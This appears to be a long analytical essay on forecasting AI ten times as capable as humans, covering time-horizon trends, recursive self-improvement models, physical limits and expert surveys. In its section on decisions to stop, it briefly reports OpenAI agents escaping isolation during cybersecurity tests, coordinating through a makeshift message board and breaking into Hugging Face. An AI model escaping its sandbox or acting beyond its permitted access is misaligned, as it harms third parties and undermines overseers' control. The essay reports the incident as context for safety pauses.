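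*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. This is only one organisation's standard, and a small research group probably needs more judgement from its staff than many employers do. Still, the result is evidence against inferring from the index that models can already replace such staff.

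Naam also finds that the 80% horizon on real research tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend, or the forecasts based on it, would imply. If the gap between performance on tests and performance at work were constant, the doubling time measured on tests would still apply to work, but it wouldn't if the gap were widening. A few months of data from one company, with Naam's own adjustments, are too little to establish that the gap will keep widening.

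People's impressions of their own speed are an even weaker substitute for measurements. Infobae reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but there is no obvious reason why people would have become better at judging their own speed.

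## What could speed up the growth or stop it?

Extrapolating a trend assumes that its causes won't change. But AI systems could take over much of the research that improves them, which would speed up progress. Progress could also slow or stop if developers ran short of computing power, data or electricity, or if a government ordered them to stop.

The case for faster growth goes back to Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing better machines. Researchers now speak of *recursive improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. This can begin long before a machine surpasses people at everything. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), it can happen even while people stay heavily involved, if they can check and use the systems' contributions efficiently.

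Better systems could speed up progress by improving software, designing better chips or earning money that pays for more chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software because it has the shortest delay. A developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas factories usually take years to turn a better chip design into chips.

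Self-improving machines might not set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show why in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, and if the difficulty rises faster than the machines' research ability, progress slows even with machines doing all the work.

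### How much research each improvement takes

Forecasters often sum up this contest in a number called $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last one did. Each doubling therefore takes

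$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 1.2, that is 0.89, so progress accelerates. If $r$ is 0.7, it is 1.35, so progress slows.

The first doubling of software efficiency in the table takes 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for the recent pace of software progress. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
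|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 5.4 years | 20 years |
| 1 | the same | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 1.6 months | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 7 days | 1.3 years |

Raising $r$ from 0.7 to 1.2 makes an enormous difference, while raising it from 1 to 1.2 makes only a modest one at first. If $r$ stayed at 1.2 forever, the formula would give infinitely many doublings in about 3.4 years. That can't happen, so $r$ must eventually fall below 1, and the formula is useful only until then.

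The table leaves out any sudden jump at the moment of automation, which could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-days every day, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing to run than today's, and it uses all of the company's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers.

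Estimates of $r$ come mostly from historical data. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared software progress with growth in the number of researchers and found that software had probably grown faster, which implies an $r$ above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues use, got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Their 90% intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a slowdown.

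Cunningham and colleagues argue that software progress doesn't accelerate by itself while the amount of research labour stays fixed. As evidence, they cite work by Eth and Davidson and a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho of ways to estimate research returns. Any acceleration would have to come from the labour that AI adds.

Chan and colleagues calculate from Ho and Whitfill's averages that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. Their model gives a slightly faster speed-up than the formula above because it assumes that doubling the number of researchers at any given moment makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though they also warn that extra researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, with the same $r$ of about 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

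Historical data may also give the wrong value for $r$. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, so some gains attributed to researchers may have depended on more chips. That would make $r$ too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. However, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make $r$ too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting authors of published papers, although leading companies don't publish much of what they do.

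In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are best read as informed guesses. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of them accepted that the range for how far software can improve should have been much wider, with more weight on very large intelligence explosions.

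### Is the loop already running?

AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research and development. Anthropic reports that they wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026 they completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% early that year. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though only at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people could finish in hours or days.

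None of this measures how much faster research goes, since writing code is only part of it. Choosing well what to try next may matter more. Anthropic compared its models' choices of research steps with its own researchers' choices. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview chose better in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to estimate the strength of the loop:

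- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when models gain a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- how many points models gain when algorithms improve.

Progress accelerates, even with no growth in staff or chips, if the product of the three quantities is above 1. The first is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is estimated at about 6.5, the number of points gained by making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

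The recent figure looks lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a loop strength of roughly 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, though they think the loop is getting stronger.

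Small changes to the inputs could reverse that result. The paper also cites an estimate by Ho that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, instead of three times. With that rate and everything else unchanged, the required gain falls to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But the fourfold gain is very likely an exaggeration, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it applies only to human work. In one estimate, staff salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing models. If people's work contributes a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by about 59%, or only 3% a point. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore seems somewhat more likely to be right than wrong.

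A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At a strength of 0.56, one unit of improvement leads to another 0.56, then 0.31 and so on, for a total of about 2.3. METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed since October 2025, and attributed most of the change to AI's help. A loop below the threshold may explain this, so the finding doesn't show that progress had become self-sustaining. Only a self-sustaining loop would keep speeding up if the company stopped adding staff and chips. No developer has stopped adding them, so nobody has observed this directly.

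Revenue could make up for a software loop that is too weak on its own. Better models bring in customers and investors, whose money buys more computing. Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model adds these economic effects to the software loop, so loops that are each too weak can together pass the threshold. They leave these effects out of their main calculation, mostly to keep it simple and because the larger economic loops work more slowly.

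### What research needs besides researchers

A million AI researchers would still need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. Suppose a company has 90 units of computing for experiments and 10 for its largest training run. If it can learn something useful only from experiments at least 1% as large as that run, it has enough computing for 900 of them. Extra researchers could choose better experiments, but they couldn't run more. If experiments a hundred times smaller were just as informative, the company could run 90,000.

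Better algorithms don't automatically help, because they let both the experiments and the final run do more, so the experiments have to keep up with a more ambitious target. Chan and colleagues say that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Scaling laws might help, since they let researchers predict the results of large runs from very small ones. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra research labour can replace computing, but their findings were inconclusive.

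Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought much larger gains when developers used a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping at all once they get ahead of the available computing power. In that case, an automated laboratory would have to wait for more chips.

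Training takes time as well as chips. The longest runs can last three months or more, so at most four can be done in succession each year. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient algorithms could shorten them, but a developer who uses a doubling of efficiency to halve a run's length can't also use it to train a more capable model. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

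Good data may be harder to get. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can partly make up for this where a program can check their attempts, as in mathematics and coding. A program can also check some AI research, such as whether a change made training faster, but less of biology.

This could make progress very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which people need for most other work. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so a laboratory's models could improve rapidly at making other models efficient while hardly improving at running a hospital. Even the narrow gains might come quickly and then slow. If two processes each use half of the computing and AI makes only one of them 100 times as efficient, the whole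 becomes just under twice as efficient, and improving that process further adds almost nothing.

Over several years, developers can overcome the limits of a fixed stock of chips by building more. The world's total AI computing has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, even if chips became 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, electricity use would rise about 2.4-fold a year, and more than 70-fold in five years. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so this growth can't continue for long without much more efficient chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. A memory shortage would delay finished machines even if every other part were plentiful.

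Power, memory and money limit how fast computing can grow, but even if construction stopped tomorrow, developers could keep improving software on the machines they have. How strongly the loop works on fixed hardware therefore matters most if hardware growth fails.

### Decisions to stop

Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. These cancellations slow growth only if companies can't build elsewhere.

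Companies may also stop for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during cybersecurity tests coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. A short pause by one company makes little difference to a forecast measured in decades.

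Governments could do much more. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that governments consider requiring developers to meet safety conditions before continuing, limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and preparing ways to verify international agreements. A lasting agreement to impose such limits could prevent the forecast from coming true even if there were no technical obstacles. A temporary agreement would slow progress less than its length suggests if it paused training but let chip factories keep running. With computing growing 3.3-fold a year, developers would end a one-year pause with more than three times the computing they had at the start.

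### Objections to runaway growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on implausible assumptions about growth. Ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can slow a whole process, and exponential growth in computing has often brought only steady gains in performance. He attacks the assumption of *hyperbolic* growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows, so that the quantity would become infinite at a definite date. Genewein and colleagues agree that frictions normally end such growth well before that date and bend the curve into an S.

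Chan and colleagues have a good reply to the argument that ideas get harder to find, because $r$ already accounts for that difficulty, and the supply of research may grow faster than the difficulty does. Thorstad's point about steady gains limits what an explosion would achieve. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, even a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would add only about 45 points to the Epoch index, or roughly three years' progress at the recent pace, though making that progress in one year would still be a dramatic change. A system ten times as capable as a person doesn't require hyperbolic growth, so someone can accept most of Thorstad's argument and still expect such a system within decades.

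The computer scientist Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, also doubted that growth would run away, yet he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. One of his examples shows how endless improvement can have a limit. If the first generation of a system improves by 50% and each later gain is half the last, the system never becomes more than twice as good as it was at the start. But the limit depends heavily on the fraction. If each later gain is 95% of the last, the limit is 11 times as good. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with a tenfold improvement.

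Walsh also argued that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it, and he considered this among his strongest arguments. He noted that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but better speech recognition hadn't improved deep learning. This was a fair point about the systems of 2016. It applies much less to models that write software, because writing and testing software is a large part of how people improve AI. It still applies somewhat to any part of research that depends on judgement, though the 64% result suggests that models are starting to do that part too.

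He also asked why human intelligence should be a tipping point, when it is just one level on a wide spectrum. It may not be special in general, but people currently do the AI research, so a system that can replace them cheaply changes how much research gets done in a way that a slightly weaker system doesn't. The level that matters is that of a good AI researcher, and a system could reach it while still being worse than most people at cooking or comforting a child.

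In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to adapt and risky uses need long testing. They also think people are close to the best possible performance on many real-world tasks. For example, they predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections.

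Their argument about slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish it. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies know the work well and would gain a competitive edge by automating it. Slow adoption elsewhere would reduce revenue and the practical experience available for training, but it wouldn't prevent a very capable system from existing. The claim about how much room there is for improvement is more directly relevant to the forecast, and that room varies by task.

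### Limits that bind any machine

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computing. Erasing one bit of information must release at least

$$k_BT\ln 2$$

of energy as heat, where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. This is the *Landauer limit*. At room temperature it is about $2.87\times10^{-21}$ joules. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, gives about $10^{-17}$ joules for switching one element of a modern computer, a figure from 2017. That is roughly 3,500 times the limit.

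Whole chips are much further from the minimum energy, because each arithmetic operation involves many switches and the chip also has to move data. An Nvidia H100 does about $10^{15}$ operations a second on about 700 watts, or $7\times10^{-13}$ joules per operation. If an operation has to erase 100 bits, the chip uses about 2.4 million times the minimum energy needed to erase them.

The Landauer limit is also far above human level. A 20-watt machine operating at the limit and erasing 100 bits per operation could do about $7\times10^{19}$ operations a second. That is 70,000 times Carlsmith's estimate of what it takes to match the brain, and 7,000 times the higher figure that Takahashi uses. A tenfold advantage wouldn't require anything near perfect efficiency, because a data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain. Takahashi does warn that conventional computers would need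 a great deal of energy to go far beyond human performance. Machines that never erase information could in principle avoid the limit, though nobody knows when a practical one might exist.

The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a large machine can work together. During one tick of a two-gigahertz clock, light travels 15 centimetres. A signal that crosses a 300-metre data centre and returns takes at least two millionths of a second, or 4,000 ticks. Designers therefore have to let distant parts work independently much of the time. Still, light crosses the building in about a thousandth of the time that the quickest signals take to cross a human cortex. Takahashi points out that delays matter more for copies spread around the world. When connections fail, such a system has to choose between answering at once and making sure all its copies agree.

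Mathematics sets limits that better hardware can't remove. Suppose a program finds the best order for 20 jobs by trying every order. Adding one job multiplies the number of orders by 21, so a computer ten times as fast couldn't handle even one more job in the same time. Other problems are undecidable, which means no program can solve every case. One example is determining whether a given program will ever stop. Walsh notes that people usually get by with shortcuts that give good answers without guaranteeing the best ones, and machines can do the same. Since these limits apply to people too, they are little help in predicting whether people or machines will do better in practice.

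Chaotic systems limit prediction in a similar way, because small errors in measuring them grow exponentially, and no amount of intelligence can recover information that the measurements don't contain. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements ten times as accurate extend the useful forecast by only about a week. The gain is even smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors at small scales grow faster. Meteorologists generally put the limit for detailed forecasts at around two weeks.

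On some tasks, such limits are close to human level. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful child, and no system can predict fair coin tosses better than a person who guesses. Elections may be nearly as hard to forecast as Narayanan and Kapoor think. But in mathematics, engineering and software, people make many mistakes and leave many solvable problems unsolved, and none of these limits is known to stop a machine from doing ten times as well.

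## When do forecasters expect such a system?

None of the main surveys covers when a digital system will be ten times as capable as a person. Forecasters mostly give dates for human-level AI, which they define in very different ways, or for AI that could replace an AI company's researchers. We have to estimate the time from there to "ten times more capable" ourselves.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their answers from April and May 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers people who had published at leading AI venues. It came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, according to Portfolio.hu's Hungarian article on the results, *Nem csak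 a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and its date comes from its list of questions in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, leads the AI Futures Project, whose latest forecast appears in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collects statements by heads of AI companies.

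| Who and when | Event | Condition | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 (80% chance) | 2050 |
| The same panel's superforecasters | Same | Same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
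| The same survey | Machines could take over every occupation | Same | 2098 |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | None | 2029–2031 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including one in robotics | None | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
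| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI is broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things | None stated | 2026 or 2027 |
| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | AI is more intelligent than any single human | None stated | End of 2025 |

### Why definitions move the date by decades

The Forecasting Research Institute set one of the hardest standards. A commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In a footnote, the institute describes the standard differently, as exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

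The date of 2050 applies only if the event happens before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, and the conditional forecast puts 25% of the probability before 2039 and 75% before 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On a straight line between the last two dates, the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. (This is rough, because it treats the medians of separate answers as one person's forecast.)

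Panelists were also predicting whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as predicting whether it will exist. The institute had earlier revised its *Introducing LEAP* after critics objected that one headline result, from a similarly worded question, reflected expected agreement among panelists rather than a plain probability.

The two AI Impacts dates are hard to reconcile. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. It defines full automation of labour as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the researchers' median date for full automation was 56 years later. AI Impacts doesn't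 know why the gap is so large. People may think of exams and programming when they read "task", and of nurses and plumbers when they read "occupation".

The form of the question also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an event has a 50% chance, and others for the chance by a given year. In earlier rounds, the second form produced later dates. Analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 20 years and 30% within 50. If we extend a straight line, the chance reaches 50% after 80 years. If we instead assume that the yearly risk stays the same, it takes 90.

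80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that Metaculus's standard is both too strict and too loose. The system has to assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date a system meets the standard, even if AI could already do most office work. But the tests don't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

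On the loosest definitions, human-level AI may already exist. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of researchers thought so. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September that GPT-6 Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on insider.gr. A stricter definition would require consciousness. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts on computer systems with subjective experience, and the median estimate was a 50% chance that one would exist by 2050.

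### From human level to ten times

Experts disagree widely about how quickly much stronger systems would follow human-level ones. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed about 170 people. The median answer was a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answer for two years was again 10% in both surveys, while the median for thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022.

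Others expect a much shorter interval. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives about nine months after the first AI that outperforms the best programmers. Cotra, now at METR, is quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. In the Cybernews poll, only 5.9% of researchers thought that superintelligence already existed, about a quarter of the share who thought AGI did, and 12.7% expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years.

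Ten times human capability is, on most readings, a much smaller step than superintelligence, and we can estimate how long one version of it would take. AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it may cost five times as much as a person, so it would do a fifth of a person's work for the same money. Its cost would have to fall 50-fold for it to do ten times the person's work for that money. If costs keep falling fourfold a year, that would take about 2.8 years. If algorithms stopped improving and computing per dollar grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would take nearly ten years.

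A system that matches experts may well work ten times as fast as they do from the start, so for speed there could be no interval between matching them and being ten times more capable. For quality of thought, such as matching ten experts on a problem they can't divide among themselves, no survey gives a date, and falling costs don't help us estimate one.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Predictions that machines would soon do whole jobs have a poor record. In 1965, the economist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. Musk's deadline passed at the end of 2025, when the best agents could complete only a few per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor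 Index.

Forecasts of test results, by contrast, have often underestimated AI. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. In spring 2026, when the record for METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3.1 hours.

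The same experts gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings, so even at METR's old doubling time of seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. The median expert therefore expected a sharp slowdown, but the first three weeks provided no evidence of one.

Mathematics may provide an even bigger surprise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof, made with Claude, of one of these problems, the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has cut it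 from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If it does, the problem was solved 14 years before 2040.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test results and to overestimate how soon good results lead to AI doing whole jobs. A forecast date for human-level AI depends partly on both, and these errors have opposite effects on it, so we can't correct the date just by moving it earlier or later. Recent accuracy doesn't show whose long-range forecast to trust either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

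Long-range forecasts have mostly moved earlier. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. The Metaculus median was 2062 in 2020, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), and has since moved about thirty years earlier. If further moves in the same direction were certain, forecasters should make them now, but the direction sometimes changes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026.

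### The change in November 2026

In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. By 10 November, he and all his co-authors thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Their reason was METR's report that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, a level that their *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later.

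METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3, and the lower end would hardly justify such a large revision. Anthropic also withheld the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI then published more detailed data about its own research and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. One company's partly secret data deserves some weight, but probably not enough to move a forecast by more than a year.

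In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that the AI Futures Project's older method also had serious weaknesses. The project had extrapolated time horizons to the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. But nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does. The project now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which is closer to what it wants to predict but much harder to measure.

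### What forecasters know and what they stand to gain

Employees of AI companies expect much faster progress than other people. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

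Anthropic's staff use the best models all day and see unreleased ones, so they have information that the public lacks. But many also own shares that become more valuable if investors believe them, and people who think AI will soon be very powerful are more likely to apply to work there. We can't tell from the difference in opinion how much each of these factors contributes to it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found a similar divide. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies, although both groups understand the technology.

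The surveys of researchers have the opposite gap, because they probably under-represent staff at leading companies, which now publish less. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. Independent forecasters also have some ties to the industry. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work there. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who has warned of disaster within months. Agreement within such a small circle is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers, though these ties don't show that the forecasts are wrong.

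### The case for much slower progress

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no language model, however powerful, would ever learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Models could answer such questions within about a year. He later argued that errors compound as a model writes, so long answers almost always go wrong. Models now solve difficult problems after writing long chains of reasoning, so they must be able to correct many of their own errors.

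LeCun's better argument is about learning from the physical world. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they have already learned how objects behave from years of seeing and moving. No robot learns new physical skills so easily, and LeCun thinks this will take a different kind of model, one that predicts how the world will change. He has since left Meta to build such models at his own company, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. Despite his doubts about current models, in October 2024 he thought human-level AI might be about ten years away.

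Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. As a general claim about progress, the title has aged badly. In May 2022 he offered a more useful test, five things that he predicted AI wouldn't be able to do in 2029, and said that a system that did three of them would count as AGI:

- follow a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
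- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turn proofs written for mathematicians into a form that a computer can check.

The Riemann proof suggests that AI can already do the last task or soon will. The kitchen task still looks out of reach. The Bun translation was more than 50 times as long as the program Marcus asked for, but it introduced 19 known faults and had an existing program to copy. Marcus could therefore still win on his own terms, though his demand for reliability has been a better guide than his claim that AI was hitting a wall.

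In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made perhaps the strongest case that AGI was still about a decade away. He expected the remaining problems to be solved, but slowly. Agents couldn't learn continuously from their work, for example, and each extra "nine" of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes about as much effort as the last. He knew this from working on self-driving cars at Tesla, where impressive demonstrations came many years before a dependable product.

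Coding agents then improved faster than Karpathy seems to have expected. In January 2026 he wrote that within weeks he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming by hand to leaving about 80% to agents. But models still don't learn reliably after release, and OpenAI's agents needed help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. A decade from October 2025 is also well within "decades", so Karpathy's scepticism is a reason to doubt forecasts of 2027, but not the forecast that such a system could exist within decades.

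### What "within decades" requires

If "within decades" means 20 to 30 years, the deadline falls between 2046 and 2056. The forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is the best test, because it is one of the slowest and includes the chance that AGI does not arrive this century. The table uses their unconditional answers, joins the known points with straight lines, and adds the three or ten years it might take for the cost of a system to fall 50-fold.

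| Delay after AGI | Chance of ten times by 2046 | Chance of ten times by 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | about 27% | about 44% |
| 10 years | less than 20% | about 33% |

These experts therefore imply that such a system is somewhat more likely than not to miss even the later deadline. But they also imply at least a one-in-three chance that it will exist by then, which is enough to support the claim that it *could*.

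Most other forecasts support a stronger claim. AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence would already be cheaper than people, so its cost would have to fall at most tenfold. At the same two rates, that would take between 1.7 and 5.7 years, moving the median forecast from 2042 to between 2044 and 2048. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. The forecasts of 2032 from Metaculus and 2027 from the AI Futures Project leave room for a delay of well over a decade.

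These forecasts make different assumptions about obstacles. AI Impacts' respondents assumed that science would continue undisrupted, and the AI Futures Project assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a long pause would make their dates inapplicable rather than wrong. Only one median in the first table, 2098 for full automation of labour, is clearly later than the deadline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an AI Impacts survey, reported an even later median for the same question, 2116, but its respondents still gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037.

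## Could such systems become common?

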